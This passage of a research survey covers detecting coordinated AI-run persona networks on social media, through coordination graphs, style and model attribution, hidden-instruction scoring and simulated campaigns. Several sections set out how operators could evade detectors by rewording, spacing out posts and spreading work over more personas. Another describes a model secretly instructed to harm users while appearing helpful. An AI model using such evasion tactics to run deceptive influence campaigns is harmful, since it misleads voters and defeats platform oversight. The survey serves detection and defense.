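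Raszewski and De Kock tested writing style under harder conditions, on operators new to their model. For each Wikipedia investigation, they trained a model on the edit summaries of the operator's most active account. They then tested whether it could distinguish the summaries of the operator's other accounts from those of unrelated editors working on the same articles. For their best method, they first trained the model on thousands of past investigations so that it could adapt quickly to a new one. This method reached an AUC of 0.79 and a precision of 69 percent. About a third of the samples came from sockpuppets, far more than an investigator would encounter in practice. They concluded that the tool could support human investigators but not replace them. They didn't test it on text that a language model had rewritten.

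### Building a coordination graph

Most detection methods start with a graph of the relations between accounts, because these reveal more than single accounts do. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts that have done the same thing, such as sharing a link or reposting a message. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) weights these lines with a formula first used for scientists who write papers together. If *n* accounts share an item, the formula adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the weight of the line between each pair, so an item shared by only two accounts counts for much more than one shared by thousands.

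Suppose six accounts post about a ballot measure. Three are personas presented as a nurse, a machinist and a teacher, and the other three belong to real voters named Ana, Ben and Cal.

| Shared link | Who shared it | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure policy report | nurse, machinist, teacher | 1/2 |
| Blog post | nurse, machinist, teacher | 1/2 |
| Local video | nurse, machinist | 1 |
| School fundraiser | teacher, Ana, Ben | 1/2 |
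| Viral newspaper story | all six | 1/5 |

1. **Join the accounts.** The viral story alone connects all 15 possible pairs, so the unweighted graph tells an investigator nothing.
2. **Add up the credits.** The nurse and the machinist score 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1/5 = 2.2. The teacher scores 1.2 with each of them. The three pairs among the teacher, Ana and Ben score 0.7, and the other nine pairs score 0.2.
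3. **Discount for time.** The 2025 model reduces the credit as the gap between two posts grows. If credit halved every hour, two accounts that posted the video ten minutes apart would keep 89 percent of it, while two that posted the fundraiser a day apart would keep almost none.
4. **Remove weak lines.** Even without the time discount, a cut-off of 1 leaves only the lines among the three personas.
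5. **Look for dense groups.** The remaining triangle is the suspected network.

Real graphs can have millions of connections, and software searches them for clusters. Iannucci and colleagues also keep links, hashtags, replies and reposts in separate layers before combining the evidence. Otherwise an operator could hide the real connections by having its accounts follow or like people at random.

### How much synchrony chance can explain

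The cut-off of 1 worked because the example was built that way. On a real platform, an investigator needs to know how often independent people would act just as close together in time. In a follow-up, *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) test this statistically. For each item that two accounts both acted on, they measure the average gap between one account's action and the other's next one. They then randomize the times 100 times and count how many random versions give a gap at least as short. If 2 of the 100 do, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.03. Finally, they combine the p-values of all the items the pair shared.

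The answer depends on what the randomization preserves. They tried four versions on the 26 takedown campaigns and calculated how often the coordination signal was strong enough for a fast algorithm to detect that a group existed:

- With times spread evenly over the whole period in the data, 84 percent of the graphs passed.
- With times spread over each account's own active period, 81 percent passed.
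- With each account's daily and weekly habits preserved, so that two people who both post at lunch don't look suspicious, 54 percent passed.
- With times drawn from the moments when anyone acted on the item, so that a rush to share a viral post doesn't count, 36 percent passed.

A small group is also harder to detect in a larger crowd. Iannucci and colleagues score each pair of accounts as −ln(*p*) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. Their fast test works for a small group of *k* accounts among *n* when the average score inside the group exceeds √*n*/(*k* − 1). The formula assumes large numbers, so it gives a rough guide. For ten personas among 100 accounts, the threshold is 1.1, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.12. It rises to 3.5 among 1,000 accounts (a p-value of about 0.01) and 11.1 among 10,000 (5 to 6 in a million). One shared item can add at most 3.6 to the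 score, so in the largest crowd the personas would have to coincide on several items each.

Combining several kinds of action lowered the threshold less than it could have, because most pairs of accounts coincided in only one or two kinds, and different parts of an operation used different ones. In theory, four independent kinds with equally strong signals would halve the threshold.

The same tests show that unusual density is not reliable evidence of a coordinated network, though it is commonly treated as such. Iannucci and colleagues found a cluster denser than chance in nearly every graph, even when the cluster overlapped with the real operation no more than a random set of accounts did. When they pooled all kinds of action, typically between 4 and 22 percent of the accounts in the cluster belonged to the operation, depending on the randomization. The rest were mostly controls.

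Oddly, the cruder randomizations recovered the operations best. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the accounts in these datasets weren't trying to match the timing of ordinary users, perhaps because the platform never caught the ones that did. The shortened histories of the control accounts could also explain this result. Either way, good scores on takedown data may be weak evidence that a method would detect an operator who randomizes posting times.

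### Recognizing an account by its habits

A different approach is to test whether a single account acts like a member of a known operation, without using connections between accounts. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied the Internet Research Agency on Reddit. Reddit had named 944 accounts, but 797 showed no activity when the researchers collected the data, and only 99 had enough to analyze. The comparison group was 11,965 ordinary users, and the full dataset covered 38 million steps of activity from 2015 to 2018.

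Schneider and colleagues described each account by how it tends to act in different situations. Their model has 12 situations, such as having just received a reply that disagrees, and six possible actions: start a thread, comment on a post, reply in agreement, reply neutrally, reply in disagreement, or wait for a reply. An account's "policy" is a table of 72 probabilities, one for each action in each situation. If an account received 20 replies that disagreed and started a new thread after 15 of them, that entry would be 0.75. They estimated the tables by counting and by two machine-learning methods that infer a person's strategy from examples, then trained a classifier to distinguish the tables of troll accounts from those of ordinary accounts.

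The best behavioral method scored 94.9 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, averaged here over trolls and ordinary users. A classifier that used the text of the posts scored 91.2 percent. With only an account's first three actions, the behavioral method scored 91.4 percent and the text classifier 74.2 percent. New trolls often started several threads in quick succession, while new users usually began by replying to somebody.

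Much of this signal seems to come from the mix of actions rather than any complex strategy. After ten actions, a simpler method that counted action types and the rough length of pauses scored 89.8 percent, about the same as the policy tables. Half of the trolls mainly started threads, about a third mainly commented on posts, and few replied to other commenters. Three accounts that the classifier consistently missed spent more of their time replying, one of them 77.5 percent. Their posts showed no clear sign of state sponsorship, so Reddit may have flagged them wrongly or identified them from private technical data.

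The behavioral method also lost its advantage on simulated hijacked accounts as the share of ordinary activity in their histories grew. It scored 90.1 percent, against 88.1 for the text method, when ordinary activity made up the first tenth of a history, but both scored about 86 percent when it made up half.

Nobody knows how well the method would work on an unseen operation. All 99 trolls came from the same organization, so the classifier always trained on some of that organization's accounts before classifying the others. Schneider and colleagues consider transfer to other platforms plausible but didn't test it. They also trained and tested on equal numbers of trolls and ordinary users. After ten actions, their best method wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the ordinary users. If that rate held for all 11,965 ordinary users, the method would produce about 1,020 false alarms alongside 88 correctly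 identified trolls. Even a correct result shows only that an account behaves like the agency's accounts, not that two accounts are linked to each other.

### Fans, activists and viral trends

Genuine people also coordinate, as when fans of a band push the same hashtag at the same hour, activists post from a shared script, or thousands of strangers repost a joke within minutes. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coordinated behavior, meaning exceptionally similar actions, from coordinated inauthentic behavior, which also requires deception. The paper uses data on the 2019 British election in which earlier researchers had labeled users as coordinated if they were linked by the top 1 percent of similarity scores. Di Marco and colleagues note that this label doesn't establish whether those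 users were genuine.

Researchers have tried to separate coordination from coincidence in several ways. One is to model the innocent causes, as Iannucci and colleagues do for viral items and daily routines, but this can discard real evidence too. When they modeled viral items, they found no measurable signal in half of the graphs, partly because many links in the dataset had only two sharers, leaving no others to compare the pair with. Another way is to check suspicious accounts against ordinary ones. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pantè and others, who added such controls and found no statistical evidence for the coordination between different states' operations that earlier studies had suggested.

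These methods deal fairly well with coincidence, but not with deliberate coordination among real people, such as members of a nurses' union. The union's graph could look the same as the consulting firm's, because a graph doesn't record who controls the accounts. Even common control can be innocent. Kumar and colleagues found 403 groups whose accounts had nearly identical display names and often kept to separate discussions. Raszewski and De Kock note that some Wikipedia editors use a second account for safety when they work on politically contentious articles.

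### Which signals an agent system could remove

An agent system could cheaply change much of what exposed these operators. Varied instructions and random delays would remove much of the shared style and synchronized posting. The Internet Research Agency's accounts stood out largely because they seldom joined conversations, but a language model can reply to people all day. Agents can also take thousands of irrelevant actions to hide the links they share. Separate connections and email addresses cost more, but an operator can buy them without changing the campaign.

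Other signals come from the task the personas are given. Ten personas can make a ballot measure look popular only if several of them appear in the same discussions and favor the same outcome before the vote. They can stage disagreements, but the overall effect has to help the client. Personas run without human staff still need to act together, and Di Marco and colleagues cite evidence that autonomous AI agents coordinate in patterns similar to those of real campaigns.

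An operator can weaken these signals by dividing the work among more personas. Suppose it replaces ten personas with twenty, each sharing half as many links, chosen at random from the same list. Any two personas would then have about a quarter as many links in common. A larger group is easier to detect in principle, but among 1,000 accounts the detection threshold falls only from 3.5 to 1.7, a smaller drop than the one in shared links, so the operator would be harder to detect. However, readers would less often see several personas agreeing in the same place, which is what the client is paying for.

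## Experiments on the writing style of AI personas

An operator can divide the work among more personas and randomize their schedules, but in an AI-run network a single language model often writes their posts. If that model has recognizable writing habits, a persona posing as a nurse and another posing as a machinist may share them. Style can indicate that a model wrote a post, and often which company's model it was, but it is much harder to tell from style whether two personas have the same operator.

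### How a style comparison works

Older methods count small features of a text. One of them breaks the text into runs of two to four characters, such as "ing" or a comma followed by a space, gives rare runs more weight than common ones, and compares the totals. Newer methods train a neural network to produce an embedding that reflects who wrote a text more than what it is about. LUAR, a widely used network of this kind, works roughly as follows:

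1. Researchers collect several texts from each of a large number of authors.
2. Training adjusts the network until texts by the same author get similar embeddings and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones.
3. To compare two new accounts, the software averages the embeddings of each account's posts and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
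4. The investigator chooses a cut-off by scoring pairs of accounts that have different owners.

Suppose each average had only two numbers: (0.8, 0.6) for the nurse, (0.6, 0.8) for the machinist and (0.8, −0.6) for a real voter named Ana. The nurse and the machinist would score 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, while the nurse and Ana would score 0.28.

In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) shuffled the words in each text to check that LUAR responds to style. LUAR's accuracy at identifying the author fell from 71.0 to 20.5 percent. The accuracy of a general-purpose embedding, which mostly reflects topic, fell only from 38.5 to 36.0 percent.

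Investigators can also ask a language model who or what wrote a text. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) compared this approach with style embeddings on 600 passages, each with one continuation by a person and one by a model. Style embeddings did better on speech and scripts, and GPT-4o did better on fiction and academic prose.

### Telling AI text from human text

Long AI-written texts are now fairly easy to detect. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single document and a short prompt, with no examples or web access. The 36,427 documents in their collection averaged about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 human-written English texts. The commercial detector Pangram did about as well.

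Most social media posts are far shorter. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested three detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The human passages came from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, and two small downloadable models wrote the rest. The table shows the results for the best detector, Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models.

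| Length in tokens | AI passages detected, with a cut-off for each length that allows about 5% false alarms | False alarms, with one cut-off set at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

False alarms rise on short texts because the detector averages a score over the tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more by chance. Suppose a cut-off gives a false-alarm rate α at length *n*₀, and human text has the same average score at every length. At length *n* the rate becomes 1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the number of standard deviations between the human average and the cut-off at length *n*₀. A rate of 1 percent at 200 tokens (*z* = 2.33) rises to 12.2 percent at 50 tokens.

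The right cut-off also depends on the kind of text. At 50 tokens, a simpler detector using a single cut-off wrongly flagged 13.2 percent of Wikipedia passages but only 0.8 percent of news passages. A forum would need its own cut-off, based on posts known to be human-written.

An investigator can pool an account's posts, but many short posts contain less evidence than one long text with the same number of words. If passages are independent, Janga and Zhan's figures for the simpler detector imply that catching 80 percent of AI writers, with 5 percent false alarms, would take either five or six passages of 200 tokens or about 600 passages of 10 tokens.

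Training a detector on realistic posts helps, at least on similar material. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, replying in the same threads with messages that averaged 136 characters. Their best detectors reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.97 on users who were not in the training data. The same detectors reached only 0.71 to 0.72 on posts from real Twitter accounts whose own messages had revealed that they were AI-run. The same two models wrote the training posts and the first set of test posts, while the Twitter accounts probably used a different model. Detectors without special training, including Binoculars, scored 0.54 to 0.59 on the Twitter posts, barely better than guessing.

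### Telling which model wrote a text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 responses to the same prompts from each of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model, and it correctly identified the source of 97.1 percent of the rest, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In a similar test on four smaller models, limiting responses to 100 words reduced accuracy only from 96.3 to 93.0 percent. Shuffling the words made little difference, so word choice must provide much of the signal.

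Closely related models were harder to separate. The classifier was 59.8 percent accurate at telling apart four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, against 25 percent for guessing. When Sun and colleagues changed only the settings that control how randomly one model picks its words, the classifier could tell two settings apart at most 59.6 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Two operators who use the same model with different settings would therefore be hard to distinguish by those settings alone.

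Different models' outputs also remain distinguishable when the models follow the same instructions. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) gave several models the same instructions for analyzing political statements. A classifier then labeled 600 analyses of new statements as Claude, GPT, Gemini, Mistral or "unknown", with an F1 score of 97.8 percent. Personas that share an instruction but run on different models could therefore look unrelated.

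An investigator has no such short list of candidates. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, without telling them the options. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35.1 percent of those from the other eight companies. It named the exact model version for only 1 of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, which is consistent with Anthropic's reports that the companies that made them had trained models on Claude's output.

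None of these three studies tested source identification on social media posts. Some of the cues that Fable 5.2 cited were punctuation habits, such as spaces around dashes for Claude or mixed curly and straight quotation marks for Gemini. A two-sentence post may contain no dashes or quotation marks. Sun and colleagues' classifier was right about half the time from the first token alone, but chat responses often begin with stock openings such as "Certainly!", which would be out of place in a post arguing about a ballot measure.

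Models with distinct habits may still produce similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models converge on very similar answers to open-ended prompts. In its main example, answers to a request for a metaphor about time reportedly fell into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed the answers and did not find that pattern. They also examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, and found that 20 to 32 percent exceeded the similarity score that the original paper had treated as convergence. They leave open whether models do converge in this way.

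The same problem arises when comparing personas. Posts about one ballot measure will resemble each other whoever wrote them, so an investigator should compare two suspected personas with other accounts discussing that measure rather than with random accounts from the same site.

### One model writing for many personas

The closest test of whether one model's personas sound like a single writer is *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had language models play eight kinds of customer, including an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer, in conversations with automated customer service agents. They compared the character patterns in every pair of conversations and used AUC to measure how often two conversations by the same persona were more alike than two by different personas.

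When Konnelly and colleagues wrote prompts that described each customer's traits and gave example phrases, the AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.57 across nine text setups. This is about what guessing would give, so the personas had almost no style of their own. They then specified how often each persona should hedge, ask questions, write in capitals and so on. This raised the AUC to between 0.59 and 0.67 for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Google's models stayed below 0.5. The pilot study used five conversations per persona for each agent. Longer conversations made the personas easier to tell apart.

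*The Chameleon's Limit* supports the same conclusion. Its 1,144 personas each wrote three self-introductions, and differences between personas accounted for only 17 to 51 percent of the variation in linguistic features, depending on the model. The rest was variation among texts by the same persona.

These results suggest that the nurse and the machinist would often sound alike, but a persona run by a different consulting firm on the same model might sound like both of them. Konnelly and colleagues studied whether simulated customers were realistic, so they had no reason to include a second operator. None of the studies discussed here tested linkage, which would require at least two operators who use the same model, write their own instructions and argue about the same subject. Researchers could then measure whether one operator's personas resemble each other more than they resemble the other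 operator's.

An operator might try to give each persona a real person's writing style, but models imitate individual styles poorly. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested imitations of more than 400 everyday authors and found partial success with news and email but weaker results with blogs and forums. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), no prompting strategy consistently evaded software that checks whether two texts have the same author.

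Models may be better at imitating people whose writing they can already recognize. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. The same model then tried to name the user being imitated. It succeeded at least once for 45 percent of the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and could also identify from their real comments, but for none of the 149 whom it neither rated as familiar nor could identify. Most invented voters would not be based on a writer the model can recognize.

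### Ordinary users who write with AI

Many real people now write with the same models. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI generated about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. The share is probably higher now. Desai and colleagues cite a study that labeled 31.1 percent of the text in a filtered sample of web pages from August 2026 as AI-generated, though web pages differ from forum comments. People also have an incentive to use AI. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) studied nearly one million LinkedIn posts and found that users' AI-assisted posts received more engagement than their other posts.

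AI polishing makes unrelated people sound alike. Malik and Awan took 200 posts by 50 bloggers and had a small Qwen model rewrite them to be clearer and more professional. LUAR matched 81.5 percent of the original posts to the right blogger, but only 15 percent of the rewritten ones. The rewritten posts were also harder to tell apart from one another. Correcting only grammar and spelling had a much smaller effect.

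In a group of 20 bloggers, eight original posts were enough to identify every author, but accuracy on rewritten posts leveled off at about 50 percent as more posts were added. Deliberate rewriting can also weaken the traces that both authors and models leave in text, though studies differ on how much survives.

In the earlier example of a forum with ten personas and 990 real voters, suppose that 99 of the voters polish their comments with AI, and that about half of these use the same company's model as the personas. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 109 accounts, and a perfect test for the company would narrow these to about 60. Those 60 accounts form 1,770 pairs, of which only 45 are true links. An investigator who linked every pair would therefore have a precision of 2.5 percent, even with two perfect tools.

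Sharing a model would be better evidence if the model were rare. If only two of the voters used the same model as the personas, the test would leave 12 accounts and 66 pairs, and precision would rise to 68 percent. But Desai and colleagues' results suggest that less common models are the hardest to recognize, since detectors often mistake them for Claude or GPT.

Asking where the ideas came from may be more useful. Desai and colleagues had models judge separately who wrote a text's prose and who came up with its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99.3 percent of texts with human ideas and AI prose, and to an AI in 89.2 percent of fully AI-written texts. If those rates held in the forum, this test would clear nearly all of the 50 or so voters who use AI only to polish their comments and still flag about nine of the ten personas.

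That is optimistic for short posts, which contain few ideas to judge. The test could also misclassify personas if the consulting firm supplies its own talking points, which would count as human ideas, and real voters if they ask a chatbot for arguments.

### Inferring a shared instruction

If an investigator could show that ten accounts follow the same hidden instructions, that would be much stronger evidence of a common operator than showing that they use the same model. Millions of people may use a model, but far fewer use a particular set of hidden instructions.

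Some researchers try to reconstruct a model's instructions from what it writes. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs five responses to a prompt, and *PTP* needs only one. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) considered no existing method reliable when it had only the text. *PTP* reports near-exact reconstruction, but it trains a separate network on data generated by the model that wrote the text. To use this method, an investigator would first have to know which model wrote the posts, and detectors can seldom identify the exact version of a recent model.

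Recovering a persona's instructions is also a different problem from recovering a single prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers both an attacker who tries to recover a user's prompt from one response and an attacker who tries to recover a service's standing instructions by sending many queries and collecting the answers. It assumes full access to the model's internals in both cases. A persona's instructions are closer to the standing instructions, but an investigator usually has only the posts the persona has made.

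It may be easier to test a guess about the instructions than to reconstruct them. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told a small model, Olmo 3, that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful and honest. The model answered questions about everyday dilemmas in two or three sentences, and Amram removed any answers that revealed the instruction. He then used the base version of Olmo, meaning the model before its training as an assistant, to score the answers:

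1. Calculate how probable the answer is after a description of an assistant that secretly wants to harm the user.
2. Calculate how probable it is after a neutral description.
3. Subtract the logarithm of the second probability from that of the first. A positive result favors the secret instruction.
4. Add up the results for many answers.

With 30 answers, this method distinguished the secretly instructed model from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, shown the two possible instructions and asked which had produced the answers, scored 0.48, no better than guessing. The method also distinguished a hidden goal of harming the user from a hidden goal of befriending them, with an AUC of 0.88. Pooling outputs greatly improved the results in a similar test, in which the model had a preference for either owls or trains and wrote only sequences of numbers. The AUC rose from 0.62 with one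 sequence to 0.96 with 30.

The answers were about as long as many social media posts, so the method might work on posts too. An investigator could compare the description "a local resident" with "someone paid to defeat the ballot measure while posing as a local resident" and score each account's posts under both. However, the method can only choose among the descriptions the investigator supplies. Amram also compared answers to the same questions and knew which 30 came from one source, whereas personas post in different threads and the investigator doesn't yet know which accounts belong together. The signal can also be fragile. When Amram told the models not to mention their favorite animal, the method could no longer separate owl lovers from eagle lovers in ordinary text.

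Even a reliable match wouldn't prove common control, because a campaign might give its supporters a prompt to paste into a chatbot.

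## Simulated persona networks used to test detectors

To score a detector, researchers need to know who controls each test account. Takedown data favor the networks that platforms already catch, as *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) points out. Labels assigned by people can also be unreliable. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test in which annotators labeled social spambots with less than 24 percent accuracy.

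In a simulation, researchers create the hidden network themselves, so they know which accounts belong to it. They can also change one feature at a time, such as the wording of the posts, and they don't have to deceive real people.

### How researchers build a simulated network

Researchers can test detectors on TeleTwin, which copies part of Telegram, and BotSim, which adds bots to Reddit discussions. Researchers use other simulations to study the campaigns themselves. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Southern California, examines whether agents coordinate without human direction. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole campaigns, from planning to evaluation. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a contest in which student teams ran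 bots on a fictional social network.

| Simulation | Hidden accounts | Other accounts | Model behind the hidden accounts | Detectors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonakaki and Ioannidis | 5 to 20 channels | Up to 195 real channels, or 120 in a simulated Telegram | Qwen2.5 72B | 5 |
| Qiao and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,907 real Reddit users | GPT-4o mini | 11 |
| Orlando and colleagues | 10 | 40 simulated users | Llama 3.3 70B | None |
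| Olejnik and colleagues | 1,000 (10,000 in one run) | 10,000 simulated users (100,000 in one run) | Gemma 4 31B | None |
| Vassar and colleagues | Up to 40 for each of 108 teams | 4,000 simulated citizens | Not specified | None |

Most of these simulations follow similar steps:

1. **Create the personas.** Qiao and colleagues assigned each bot an age, gender, education and location in proportions typical of Reddit, and had a model write the usernames and descriptions. In TeleTwin, each agent imitates one real channel, using its description and eight of its posts.
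2. **Build a feed.** Orlando and colleagues showed each agent up to 100 posts per round, half of them from accounts it followed. Allegrini and Spognardi (2026), in *BotVerse*, bring live posts from the social network Bluesky into a closed simulation.
3. **Give the hidden accounts a goal**, such as promoting a candidate and a hashtag.
4. **Let the agents act.** The model reads the feed and decides whether to post, reply, share or do nothing.
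5. **Return the results.** In IO Factory, a "manager" agent reviews the campaign's progress and sends private instructions to the accounts, but never posts.

Models are poor at controlling how often they do something. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis adjusted the wording of their prompts, the share of messages that agents forwarded from other channels varied from 2 to 24 percent, compared with about 10 percent on real channels. They therefore took the rates from real data and let the model choose only the content. A channel's expected number of messages in a given hour is *r* × *a* × *p*, where *r* is the number of messages it posts on an active day, *a* is the share of days on which it is active, and *p* is the share of its messages that fall in that hour. For example, a channel that posts 40 messages on an active day, is active on 90 percent of days and sends 10 percent of its messages between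 8 and 9 a.m. has an expected 3.6 messages in that hour.

### Campaigns hidden among real Telegram channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran. In their main test, they inserted invented campaigns into these messages. Each campaign channel imitated the writing style of a real channel and published ten ordinary posts a day. In most versions, it also published four posts a day promoting a fictional claim, such as a rumor that a new humanitarian corridor would open.

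They tried 20 campaign designs and five detectors. The detectors looked for channels that posted identical text within an hour, shared a link within an hour, posted in the same two-minute windows unusually often, used similar wording within six hours, or expressed a similar meaning within six hours. The last detector compared multilingual embeddings, so it could match a Russian post with an English one. The table shows the AUC for ten-channel campaigns that shared no links.

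| Campaign | Identical text | Timing | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, posted within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded and spread out, with a vague claim once a day | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Each channel in its own voice and spread out, with a vague claim once a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

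An operator can evade the detectors for identical text, timing and links with almost no effort by rewording posts, spacing them out over time and leaving out the link. The detector that compares the meaning of posts still found every campaign that pushed its claim four times a day, including those that mixed Russian and English.

The detector performed poorly on the quiet campaigns, even though its AUCs for them look fairly good. Among the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious, an average of one belonged to the reworded campaign and 0.3 to the campaign in which each channel used its own voice.

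The scoring formula helps explain this. For two channels with *c* matching pairs of posts and *n*₁ and *n*₂ posts in total, the strength of the tie is *c*/√(*n*₁*n*₂). A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. If every campaign post matches one post from each of the other campaign channels, a channel with four campaign posts among its 14 daily posts would score 5 × 4/14, or 1.43, while a channel with one among 11 would score only 0.45. Over one week in July, a tenth of the genuine channels in a similar comparison scored above 0.44, probably because many of them relay the same news.

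At the setting that caught eight of the ten channels in the hardest campaign, the detector also flagged 16.6 percent of the genuine channels. With 195 genuine channels, that would be about 32 false alarms and a precision of 20 percent. The campaign made up nearly 5 percent of all channels in this test. False alarm rates also differed by type of channel. The detector flagged 29 percent of the channels that aggregate open-source intelligence and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain.

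### The same campaigns among simulated channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis then ran campaigns inside a simulated Telegram, with 100 AI-run channels and 20 official channels whose real messages they replayed. All five detectors failed. The meaning detector had perfectly identified reworded campaigns among real channels, but its AUC fell to about 0.6 on a similar campaign in the simulation. To catch 80 percent of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the channels outside the campaign.

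The campaign channels now published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, which diluted the signal. But the main problem was that the channels outside the campaign all ran on one model and reacted to the same news, so their posts often matched in meaning. Their median score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels they imitated. Real users may also become harder to distinguish from a campaign as more of them write with AI.

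In some runs, ordinary agents could see the campaign's posts, and a few began repeating its claims in their own words. In each of the two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 channels did this, and the meaning detector flagged 11 of them. On a real platform, a voter persuaded by the invented nurse might likewise look like another of the consulting firm's personas.

### Bot detectors trained on AI-run accounts

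BotSim tests a different task, deciding whether each account is a bot. Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run 1,000 accounts that spread disinformation in six Reddit news communities while also discussing other news. They gave the bots activity levels similar to those of real users and let the model choose which posts to answer. They trained and tested 11 existing detection methods on this dataset and, where the data allowed, on five older datasets. The table shows the accuracy of four methods.

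| What the method uses | Twitter bots, 2015 dataset | Twitter bots, 2020 dataset | BotSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account statistics (AdaBoost) | 95.9% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Text (a recurrent neural network) | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Text and account statistics (RoBERTa) | 95.1% | 85.1% | 67.6% |
| Connections between accounts, with other features (BotRGCN) | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

Labeling every BotSim account as human would be 65.6 percent accurate, so the two text-based methods had learned almost nothing, even though they were trained on the same kind of bots. This may be partly because the methods are old. The detectors that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on AI-written Reddit and Telegram messages did much better on similar material.

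The best method used connections between accounts and was slightly more accurate here than on the 2020 dataset, but part of its success came from a flaw in the simulation. The human posts came from an archive, so the bots could reply to people but never get replies from them. A detector could learn to recognize accounts that no human ever answered. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they reversed some of the connections at random to imitate human replies, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they reversed more.

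Connections between accounts have also exposed real bots. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. Coordination patterns revealed the accounts, but the text classifiers of the time couldn't distinguish them from people.

### Traces of a shared goal

Orlando and colleagues told ten agents to promote a political candidate and a new hashtag among 40 ordinary agents. In one version, the ten agents knew only the goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they also met every five rounds to review results and propose strategies, which a separate agent combined into a plan.

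| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that came from teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of original posts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what two agents reposted (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Agents coordinated almost as much when they were only told who their teammates were as when they planned together. Some agents explained that they had reposted a message because teammates had already engaged with it. An operator may therefore not need a schedule or script, and investigators may find no central plan.

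The goal-only version matters most for attribution. Its agents didn't know who the others were, yet their posts and reposts were already far more alike than those of ordinary agents. If ten unrelated supporters each told an AI agent to promote the same candidate, those agents might leave much the same traces.

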